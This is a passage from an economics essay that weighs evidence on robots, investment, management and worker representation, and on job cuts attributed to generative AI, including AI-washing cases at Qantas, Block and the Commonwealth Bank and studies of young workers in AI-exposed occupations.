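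The figures are also a poor measure of unemployment. They count living horses, and owners who had no use for a horse sold it for slaughter or stopped breeding, so very few horses stood idle for long. People who lose their jobs stay alive and look for other work, and most have found it because they could learn tasks that the machine could not do. Horses were useful mainly for their muscle, and engines could replace nearly all of it. This difference made the comparison with people weak in 1960, but the comparison becomes stronger as AI takes on more of the work that people used to move into.

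## Statistical studies of automation, investment and who decides

In a single historical case, it is hard to separate the effects of a new machine from those of the boom, union or law that came with it. East coast dockers, for example, lost work to containers but also to the shift of trade towards Asia. Statistical studies reduce this problem by comparing hundreds of regions or thousands of firms that had different levels of exposure to the same technology. Most examine industrial robots, because the International Federation of Robotics publishes counts by country and industry from 1993 onwards. It defines a robot as a machine that firms can reprogram for several manual tasks, such as welding or packing, and that runs without an operator, which excludes conveyor belts and lifts.

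### Regions with more robots

Nobody recorded how many robots each American district had, so Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs*, predicted the number from each district's industries:

predicted robots per 1,000 workers = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots it added per 1,000 workers).

If carmakers add 100 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any, a district with 10% of its workers in car plants has an exposure score of 10, and a district with 1% has a score of 1. American industries might buy robots because of their own booms and slumps, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots through European industries to isolate advances in the technology. They also checked that the most exposed districts were not already following a different trend before 1990.

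According to MIT Sloan, the published version found that one more robot per 1,000 American workers lowers wages by 0.42% and the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points. If 60% of the population works, there are about 1,670 people for every 1,000 workers, so a fall of 0.2 percentage points means about 3.3 fewer jobs per robot. The total loss came to about 400,000 jobs, or roughly 0.3% of American employment.

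That total depends on a model as well as on data. Comparing districts shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, and that gap was about twice the estimated national effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled it down because people everywhere can buy the cheaper goods that robots make, and how much they scaled it down depends on how they assumed districts trade with one another. Their 2017 draft estimated the fall in employment at between 0.18 and 0.34 percentage points.

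Still, all these districts share a central bank, a federal government and a national market, so these can't explain why the districts exposed to robots did worse. This is evidence against the strict investment claim, at least at the local level. Exposure to robots was also only weakly correlated with growth in the total stock of capital, and its effect was separate from the effect of that growth. Employers in two districts could invest equally heavily with different results, depending on what they bought.

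Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Each extra robot was associated with 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing and 2.0 more outside manufacturing, so total employment hardly changed.

The finding that there was no large total loss of jobs is better established than the separate loss and gain behind it. On the stricter of the study's two measures of sampling error, neither the loss nor the gain is statistically significant at the usual level in the fullest model. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, and some of those jobs may have been reclassified rather than created. If a car plant contracts out its cleaning, for example, the cleaners move from manufacturing to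 services in the statistics. The gains also came mainly from robots in the car industry, which exports much of what it makes. Some of the jobs lost to German robots may therefore have been in other countries' car plants, which German data don't cover.

The German result fits the milder form of the investment claim, since new demand for labour seems to have offset the jobs lost to robots. It does not show that robots had no effect, because the new jobs were in different industries and mostly went to different people.

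### Why adopters grow and rivals shrink

Firms that buy robots usually end up employing more people than similar firms that do not. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) identified 598 robot buyers among 55,390 French manufacturers. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers for 27 years. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) linked Dutch customs and tax records, and Statistics Canada built a similar dataset from import records.

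| | Employment at firms that bought robots | Employment at their rivals |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2010–2015 | 10.9% higher | 2.5% lower for each 10-point rise in competitors' adoption |
| Spain, 1990–2016 | about 10% higher | significant losses |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | 4.3% higher | 6% lower for a rise of one standard deviation in competitors' adoption |
| Canada, 1996–2017 | 15% above industry average | losses |

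The Spanish estimates are from *Robots and firms*, the economists' own summary on VoxEU, and the 15% figure is from HR Reporter's *Use of robots leads to more jobs*. Lynn Wu, one of the economists who studied the Canadian data, told Knowledge at Wharton that the only job losses they found were at firms without robots, which had become less competitive and had to lay people off.

Suppose two furniture makers each employ 100 people and sell 1,000 tables. One buys robots that cut the labour needed per table by 20%, lowers its price and sells 1,400 tables, which takes 112 people. Its rival's sales fall to 700 tables, so it needs only 70 people. The firm with the robots employs 12% more people and customers buy 5% more tables, but the industry has lost 18 jobs.

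The French figures follow the same pattern. At the average level of adoption, job growth at firms with robots raised industry employment by 0.7%, while job losses at their rivals lowered it by 3.9%, a net fall of 3.2%. This total excludes any jobs that cheaper French goods created in other industries, so it is weak evidence about unemployment in France as a whole.

Even the growth of firms that adopt robots may not be due to the robots. Koch and his co-authors found that Spanish firms which were already doing better were more likely to buy robots, although their estimate still showed job growth after they adjusted for this. In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) used French data for 1994 to 2013 and found that automation led to job losses once they isolated the part that did not come from rising demand. When demand for a firm's products rises,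 it both hires people and imports robots, which makes robots look good for employment. Firm size matters too. When Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo gave large firms more weight, the difference in employment between French firms with and without robots halved to 5.4%.

These results are a problem for the dismissal claim. Many of the redundancies happen at companies that never bought robots, and treating staff better would not have kept those companies' customers. Their managers could still choose between cutting jobs, hours and pay, but competition from rivals that used robots had left them with less money to share out.

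### What happens to the displaced

A firm can grow while many of its existing workers do badly. Some of the best evidence of this comes from James Bessen, despite his optimism about labour-saving technology. Dutch firms report what they spend on outside automation services, from warehouse systems to self-service checkouts. In a draft covering 35,567 firms, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) looked for years when this spending was at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs. They used the timing of these spikes to see what happened to people who had already worked at the firm for at least three years.

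The published version of *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) estimates that workers lost 9% of one year's earnings over the five years after their firm automated, down from 10% in the draft. For someone on €40,000 a year, that is €3,600. This average includes workers who kept their jobs, so the loss for those who left must have been much larger. The loss came from days without work rather than lower daily pay. According to the draft, benefits replaced only part of it, and some older workers retired early. Workers had no such loss when firms invested in computers.

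The same group reported in *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) that automating firms grow faster than others overall, but their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate. A study that only compares headcounts over a decade would miss the people who left during the slowdown.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen studied wages at Dutch firms that bought robots. After adoption, hourly wages were 5.4% lower for workers whose tasks robots can do and 3.4% higher for everyone else. Much of this difference came from the kinds of people these firms employed. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same workers over time, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. Robots seem to have widened pay differences, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

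In Germany, robots made manufacturing workers more likely to stay at the same plant, and three-quarters of this effect came from people who moved to a different, generally better-paid occupation there. The disadvantage was mainly to young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. More of them went to university or started in services, so Dauth and colleagues think they may not have been worse off in the long run. Older workers who had to leave their plant fared worse, and many did not easily make up the lost earnings. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who lost jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less years later, whatever the reason for the firm's trouble.

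In Canada, the number of low-skilled and high-skilled jobs grew at firms with robots, while the number of middle-skilled jobs fell. Wu worries that box packers no longer have a supervisor's job to move up to. Merchant remarks that management is coming for people's jobs, but managers apparently aren't protected either. Firms with robots needed fewer of them, since machines make fewer mistakes and produce their own reports.

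All this evidence concerns robots, which make up about 0.3% of American spending on equipment and 2.1% of capital spending in manufacturing, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Robots Are Not Coming* (2022). Regions and industries could absorb a shock of that size partly because most employers had no use for a robot. The studies are therefore a good guide to who is harmed when a machine takes over some tasks, but not to how many jobs an economy would lose to a technology that most employers could use.

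### Whether more investment means less unemployment

If McGaughey is right about the cause of unemployment, countries that invest more should have less of it, and on the whole they do. In 2011, Engelbert Stockhammer and Erik Klär compared twenty rich countries and found that unemployment was higher where the capital stock grew more slowly, even after allowing for differences in labour-market institutions.

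The correlation doesn't show which causes which. In a slump, a lack of customers leads companies both to stop building factories and to dismiss workers. Richard Layard, Stephen Nickell and Richard Jackman pointed out in 1991 that capital per worker had grown enormously over the long run without any matching trend in unemployment. This counts equally against the simplest version of the investment claim and the idea that better machines must steadily push unemployment up. Robert Rowthorn replied that investment does reduce unemployment if machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other, because each new machine then needs people to work it. The disagreement is therefore partly about what kind of machines firms are buying.

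Subsidies offer a better test, because a change in the rules can make investment cheaper in one place and not in another. When the European Union redrew its map of areas eligible for subsidies, Chiara Criscuolo and her co-authors compared British areas that gained with areas that did not. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points of an investment's cost increased manufacturing employment by about 10% and reduced local unemployment. The whole effect came from small firms, while large ones took the money without expanding. This is probably the most direct support for the investment claim in this literature, since the extra jobs did not all go to people who already had work. But the study covers poorer areas with people available to hire, and a national subsidy might have less effect if workers were scarce.

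Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, studied what small Finnish manufacturers did with grants for new machinery between 1994 and 2018. They compared firms that won a grant with firms that applied and lost, using officials' written assessments to match firms with similar chances of winning. The grants averaged only €80,000, but they raised employment by 23% and left the mix of skills unchanged.

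The applications suggest why. In 74% of them the firm wanted to expand, for example by making a new product, and only 14% mentioned the workforce. One piston manufacturer bought a robot and a computer-controlled machine tool because its old equipment could not make the pistons its customers now wanted. Sales rose at the firms that won grants, but productivity did not measurably change, so selling more required more workers. Hirvonen and colleagues warn that these were small firms making specialised goods in short runs, and that the results may differ for mass production.

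The United States has run a much larger experiment through its tax system. A company that buys a machine normally deducts the cost from its taxable profits over several years. Since 2001, Congress has often let companies deduct a large part at once, a rule called bonus depreciation. For example, if a $100,000 machine gives ten equal yearly deductions and the interest rate is 7%, those deductions are worth about $70,000 today. Deducting half the cost immediately raises their value to about $85,000, which saves the company about another $5,200 in tax at a 35% rate. The saving is larger for longer-lived equipment, so industries that rely more on such equipment gained more.

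Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato found in 2020 that employment rose in the counties whose industries gained most, though earnings per worker did not. With other colleagues, they later found the same pattern among manufacturing plants. Cheaper machinery lowered costs, so the plants expanded and hired more production workers. The researchers found no sign that machines replaced people on balance.

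These findings seem to contradict Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's argument that American taxes encourage too much automation, but both can be right. The tax break covers lorries and lathes as well as robots, and robots are a tiny part of what companies buy, so the average effect mostly reflects ordinary machinery. Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang found a less encouraging result when they studied a related tax break for smaller firms, which states adopted at different times. Eligible firms bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers, but cut routine jobs.

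### The data-centre boom

The AI boom is a very different case, because investment is enormous but finished data centres need few workers. Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to Barack Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data-centre construction had raised American output by about 0.3%. The effect is small mainly because most of the money is spent on imported equipment, such as chips, which creates work in other countries. If employment rose in the same proportion as output, the boom would account for nearly half a million American jobs, many of them temporary construction jobs.

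When Meta announced a data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in 2024, it expected to spend $10 billion and employ about 5,000 construction workers at the peak, but only about 500 people once the site was running, or $20 million per permanent job. Hyundai and its partners planned to spend about $7.6 billion on a highly automated car and battery complex in Georgia and employ 8,500 people there, or about $900,000 per job. These figures are company promises, which tend to be generous when companies want tax breaks. Even so, a permanent job at the data centre takes about 22 times as much investment as a job at the Hyundai complex.

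A fair comparison would also count jobs outside the building. A power station employs few people, but thousands of factories could not run without one. A data centre could support many jobs if its customers used AI to make things people wanted to buy and still needed staff to do so. It could instead reduce employment by running software that lets a call centre manage with half its agents.

Unlike the strict investment claim, Marx's formula accounts for this difference, because it includes the share of capital spent on wages. That share is very small for a finished data centre. Several of the technology companies that McGaughey criticised have now spent far more than their $504 billion in cash, but largely on machines.

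The amount of investment probably matters most during a slump, when almost any domestic investment employs people who would otherwise be idle, even if the finished asset needs no workers. When most people already have work, a country gains little from more spending alone, and the kind of investment matters more. The Finnish grants and the American tax breaks mostly helped pay for equipment that let firms produce more with more people. It would be unwise to expect another trillion dollars of data centres to have the same effect on jobs.

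### Managers and owners

One way to test the dismissal claim is to see whether similar companies treat their workers differently when different people are in charge.

*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire, compares companies before and after they appointed a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages were 6% lower in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been, and the labour share had fallen by five and three percentage points respectively. Output, investment and employment grew no faster. When a company's exports rose, only managers without a business degree shared any of the gain with their workers.

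Companies that paid more did not do visibly worse, so these managers evidently had some freedom over pay. This supports part of the claim about dismissals. However, Acemoglu, He and le Maire did not find that managers with business degrees employed fewer people, so their study is weak evidence that a different manager would have saved jobs.

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and have a reputation for cutting staff. Their buyouts offer another test, though an imperfect one. Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and their co-authors examined thousands of American buyouts between 1980 and 2013. Two years after the buyout, employment at companies that had been publicly listed was about an eighth lower than at comparable companies, while at companies that were already privately owned it was higher by a similar proportion. The buyers may cut costs at large companies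 with lax management and provide money for expansion at small ones. They also choose which companies to buy, so some of the cuts might have happened without the buyout.

Martin Olsson and Joacim Tåg used Swedish records to link buyouts to automation more directly. They found that after buyouts of less productive companies, unemployment roughly doubled among workers whose tasks were easy to automate. The previous owners had access to the same technology but had kept these workers on. This resembles Shchekino, where managers cut jobs once the rules rewarded them for it, and it is good evidence for the dismissal claim. But these companies were less productive than their competitors, so the previous owners might have had to make the cuts eventually.

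### Workers with a say

In many European countries, the law requires some companies to let workers elect part of the board. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a German reform that ended this requirement for new stock corporations from August 1994 but kept it for most older ones, where workers held a third of the seats. They compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker representatives made no detectable difference to wages or to the labour share. Contrary to what critics of worker power would expect, companies with worker representatives invested no less than the others, and if anything more.

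Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju found much the same in Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers representation at companies with at least 150 employees. Job security improved slightly at most, and the rate at which workers quit did not change. These studies suggest that letting workers elect directors, as McGaughey proposes, would not harm investment, but they give little reason to expect it to create many more jobs. Worker directors might achieve more with a majority on the board, since a minority can always be outvoted.

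Works councils and unions can sometimes do more than a minority of directors, because they bargain over dismissals. Dauth and colleagues divided Germany into regions with high and low union membership. Robots increased workers' chances of staying at their plant about twice as much in the strongly unionised regions, and the loss of manufacturing jobs there was about a third as large. These estimates are imprecise, and the regions may differ in other ways. If the estimates are roughly right, managers with similar robots made different decisions depending on how well organised their workers were, as the dismissal claim would predict. However, workers who left their plant found it no easier to get another manufacturing job in the strongly unionised regions than in the others.

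The evidence on laws against dismissal is mixed. McGaughey cites Cambridge research on 117 countries, which found that stronger job security is associated with higher employment. But governments may find it easier to strengthen such laws when employment is already doing well. David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab found in 2006 that when American state courts recognised one kind of protection against unfair dismissal, employment fell by 0.8% to 1.7%. Employers who cannot easily dismiss people may keep their existing staff and hire fewer new ones, as New York's port employers did.

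Elected employee representatives do not seem to keep new machines out of workplaces. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini used a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces in 28 countries and found that those with such representatives were more likely to use robots, even after allowing for size and industry. This is only a correlation. Representatives may make new machines easier to introduce by negotiating retraining and job changes, or they may win higher pay and so give employers more reason to automate.

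The survey is also relevant to the design claim. If robots were mainly a means of controlling workers, we would expect workers to resist them wherever they could. These representatives did not prevent firms from buying robots, though they may have changed how firms used them, as the union at Kongsberg did with machine tools.

The evidence better supports the part of the design claim about labour costs. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen note that robots have spread fastest in countries with ageing workforces and labour shortages. In 1964 the United States ended a programme that had brought in Mexican farm workers, hoping to raise the pay of American ones. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that American farm workers' wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most Mexican workers. Growers bought machines where they were available, as they were for tomatoes, and grew less of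 some other crops. But researchers at the University of California, a public institution, had already developed the tomato harvester, so the cost of labour explains when growers bought it better than it explains why the researchers designed it.

### When the workers own the firm

In a worker cooperative, the members own the business and elect its managers, so nobody can profit by dismissing them. In 2006, John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi compared Italian cooperatives with ordinary firms. Pay in the cooperatives was about a seventh lower and changed more from year to year, while employment was steadier. Gabriel Burdin and Andrés Dean found that cooperatives in Uruguay also adjusted pay more and jobs less than ordinary firms did. When business is bad, members tend to cut everyone's pay rather than dismiss some of their colleagues.

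Burdin followed Uruguayan firms from 1997 to 2009 and found that cooperatives were about 29% less likely to close in any given period than comparable conventional firms. Ordinary employers say that protecting jobs this way would put them out of business, but it did not do so for these cooperatives, which strongly supports the dismissal claim. However, people who choose to join a cooperative may be unusually willing to accept lower pay in return for security, and an ordinary manager cannot simply impose that bargain on staff who have no share of the profits.

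A cooperative can also absorb only limited losses. Fagor, a household appliance maker in the Basque Country and part of the Mondragon group of cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013 even though its members had cut their pay and the other cooperatives had lent it money. Mondragon found new jobs or arranged early retirement for most of the members. Employees of Fagor's foreign subsidiaries, who were not members, had no such protection.

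Most of this evidence concerns bad years, after which trade may recover. A machine that permanently halves the work is a harder test. If the 100 agents in the call centre owned the business, they could install the software, halve their hours and keep their pay for as long as prices held up. Once rivals passed their own savings on to customers, they would have to find new work for the centre, live on half their old income, or leave jobs unfilled as people left. They would probably dismiss fewer people than an outside owner, but they would still have only half as much work to share.

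## Employers' explanations and employment data since generative AI

Many employers announce that they are cutting jobs because of generative AI, software that produces text, code and images, whereas economists had to work out the effects of robots from years of customs and tax records. The best-known tally of the job-cut announcements comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work.

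### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The *Challenger Report* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) totals the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It added AI as a reason in 2023, alongside older ones such as restructuring, closures and economic conditions.

| | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
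| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The overall totals are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The latest AI figures are from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The May figures are from CME Group (2026). Subtracting the totals to July in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the row for August to October.

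AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, partly because cuts for all other reasons halved. Government bodies announced 92% fewer cuts than in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually counts more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges a month, so the 142,393 AI cuts announced in eleven months equal less than 1% of the total.

The monthly figures swing too much to measure how far AI has spread through workplaces. They fell close to zero in late summer and rose again in November, but the number of people AI replaced is very unlikely to have changed that way. A few large announcements drive the count, and some cover cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The company is based in Ohio, which led all states that month with 15,790 announced cuts, up from 1,380 a year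 earlier, so Challenger probably recorded several years of planned cuts in a single month. CME Group warns that the count does not separate layoffs due soon from those planned for later.

The reason a company gives for job cuts is also unreliable. Suppose a company's sales are falling, so it merges two departments, dismisses 50 people and gives the remaining staff an AI assistant. It could truthfully attribute the cuts to economic conditions, restructuring or AI. Challenger records what the company says, and nobody checks whether the assistant does any of the work the 50 people did.

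### AI washing

When a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway, critics call it AI washing. The phrase is modelled on greenwashing, and American regulators had earlier used it for companies that exaggerated the AI in their products. Companies have an obvious motive, since one that replaces staff with AI sounds better run than one that has lost customers. But investors do not seem very impressed. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, examined how share prices reacted to AI-linked layoffs and found an average return close to zero.

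Companies may also avoid mentioning AI because it upsets staff and customers. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it, and in the first months none said yes. Some of those employers may have been telling investors something different. Employers can therefore either overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs, and only the details of a case show which they did.

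On 10 November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced that a deal with the consulting firm Accenture would affect about 850 office jobs, or 3% of its Australian workforce. The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, blamed the "unprecedented" pace of AI. CNA's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs* (2026) quotes her as saying that "standing still is not an option for us". The Australian Services Union accused the airline of using AI as an excuse to move jobs to India. In Australian Aviation's *'Keep your word'* (2026), the union says Qantas assured staff in August that it had no plan to offshore any Australian jobs, and asks what has changed since.

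Qantas's account of the deal mostly supports the union. According to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026), Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work, and automation and AI will transform it further "over time". If AI could already do these jobs, Qantas would not need people in India to do them. Qantas's annual profit had also fallen by a fifth, and fuel had become more expensive. AI may still have influenced the decision, because Accenture could offer a lower price for a multi-year contract if it expected to automate the work later. But Qantas has outsourced jobs before without using AI. In 2020 it replaced about 1,800 ground workers with contractors, which Australian courts ruled illegal because the airline could not prove that it had not acted partly to avoid future strikes.

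Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, is harder to judge. In February 2026 it announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 staff. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, said that the business was strong and that much smaller teams could do more with AI tools. Sceptics pointed out that Block's workforce had more than tripled between 2019 and 2023. Dorsey agreed that the company had overhired during the pandemic but said it had corrected this in 2024. The cuts would leave Block with about as many employees as it had at the end of 2020.

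Dorsey also said that he could have made the cuts gradually as the technology developed, but preferred to act at once. This is evidence for the dismissal claim because a profitable, growing company could choose when to cut jobs and perhaps how many. By his own account, the decision rested partly on what AI would soon make possible.

The best-documented case is much smaller. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them, and it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the 45 people stay. The bank may have honestly overestimated its bot, in which case this was not AI washing. The mistake came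 to light because the staff knew how many calls they were answering and had a union that could take the bank to a tribunal, whereas most employees whose jobs are cut "because of AI" have neither such information nor such a union.

### What executives say in surveys

Executives have less reason to impress anyone when they answer a confidential survey. Tangermann reported in August 2026 that more than 90% of executives in one such survey had seen no effect of AI on employment at their firms. The survey, published in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), was older than the coverage suggested. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected the number of people their firm employed over the previous three years. The five possible answers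 ranged from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%.

The share who answered "no impact" ranged from 81% in Australia to 95% in Germany, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. Executives thought AI had reduced employment by 0.14% in Britain and raised it by 0.32% in Australia.

These answers are good evidence that AI had not yet caused large job losses at typical firms, but they can understate its effects. Only 69% of the firms used AI at all. If the others all answered "no impact", up to about 14% of the firms using AI saw some effect. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues treated every decrease of more than 5% as 7.5%, so a company that cut 40% of its staff, as Block did, would count as cutting 7.5%. Two-thirds of the job cuts that American employers have attributed to AI since 2023 came after the survey ended.

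The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years. About a quarter thought it would reduce employment at their firm, and the average forecast was a fall of 0.7%, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. In early 2025, British executives expected a fall of 0.8%, and by the following winter they expected 1.4%. Some of the British firms told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving.

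Another survey suggests that many employers have cut jobs before seeing results from AI. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives for the *Harvard Business Review*. About 60% said they had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, and 29% said they were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

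It is hard to believe both surveys. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since an executive who cut jobs in anticipation of AI could truthfully say that AI had had no effect so far. The samples probably matter more. The central banks that ran three of the four national surveys recruit executives individually and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys can attract many people who pretend to be executives. It is unclear whether the *Harvard Business Review* survey had this problem. Its 60% figure is probably too high for the economy as a whole, but the contrast between anticipated and actual effects is more believable because the same people answered both questions.

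### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records don't depend on what employers choose to say. The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help someone do in half the time. Exposure therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it.

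Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three less exposed groups. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%.

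Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, so the gap does not mean that 19% of them are out of work. Some who would once have started in an exposed job may have started in a less exposed one, which widens the gap by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in the others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where people mostly use it to help them work. This is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, because most other explanations don't account for the pattern.

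Higher interest rates are a rival explanation. American rates rose from almost zero in early 2022 to more than 5% in 2023, which hurt some industries more than others. But young workers in the most exposed occupations fared 17.9 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed before the economists allowed for interest rates, and 17.8 points worse afterwards. Leaving out technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic, did not remove the gap either.

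Education makes a much bigger difference. Exposed jobs are often graduate jobs, and the gap shrank to 9.1 points once the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. They reply that education may be part of how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. That is possible, but these data cannot distinguish it from a graduate job market that weakened for some other reason. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge that some differences between occupations began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

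Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in government data and then looked for it in earlier periods. In exposed industries, young workers' employment fell behind by about 16% more than older workers' did in the recent period, compared with 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 crisis. Young people in this kind of work had therefore fallen behind before generative AI existed. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs after those recessions, whereas recently they have not. The result is also less secure in the monthly household survey, where a change in how Meng and Chen combined the data reduced it from about 12% to 2%.

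Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to hiring. Separations (people quitting or losing their jobs) fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Meng and Chen are less sure, because the balance between hiring and separations depends on whether one counts people who start and leave within the same three months. There is also some evidence of dismissals, including a study that found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

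A general hiring slowdown in exposed jobs, whatever its cause, would appear first among the young, because junior staff leave or move up more often. Suppose a firm has 100 junior and 100 senior staff, and 30% of the juniors and 5% of the seniors leave or move up each year. The firm normally replaces them all, but then cuts hiring at both levels by 20%. After three years it has about 87 juniors and 97 seniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that such a slowdown could explain the age pattern, but point out that the same gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree.

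Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not, as economists did for robots, would help, but the results so far conflict. In the studies that Meng and Chen review, American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff, but Danish workplaces that adopted it had no such decline, and firms that gave programmers an AI assistant hired more beginners. Firms that adopt AI early also differ from other firms before they adopt it, as Spain's robot buyers did.

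### Jobs that employers never filled

The Burning Glass Institute, an American research group, and RAISE US looked at white-collar employment as a whole. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in late 2026, but would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued at its rate from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

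The size of the estimated shortfall depends heavily on the trend line used for comparison. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 for a similar set of industries and finds a shortfall twice as large. Neither line shows what would have happened without AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The decline also began within six months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised any work around it. From 2022 to 2025, American tax law also made software development more expensive by requiring companies to deduct the cost over five years instead of at once.

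Recent evidence on entry-level jobs fits the AI explanation somewhat better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while that share hardly changed in the whole economy.

French employers seem to have adjusted similarly. According to research on permanent contracts that Meng and Chen cite, employers hired fewer young people for highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer young people's contracts in those jobs.

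### Work that AI does and work that managers expect it to do

Some jobs have gone because AI now does the work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company stopped recruiting, and its workforce shrank mostly as people left. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had reduced service quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again, although the assistant still did most of the work.

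Managers have cut other jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, as at Procter & Gamble and, to some extent, Block. Britain's Employment Rights Act allows for this by covering expected as well as actual falls in the need for a kind of work. These cuts are the strongest recent support for the dismissal claim, since people lose their jobs before any machine can replace them. Employers who are wrong may rehire, though often not the same people.

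The rest are ordinary cuts, due to falling sales, cheaper labour abroad or too much hiring in 2021. Job losses in statistics on exposed occupations can reflect all of these causes, because the same office jobs are easy to automate, easy to move abroad and common in companies that over-hired. The causes also overlap. A company may cut jobs when it needs to save money, then not refill them because it has pressed its remaining staff to use AI.

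### What missing hires mean for the dismissal claim

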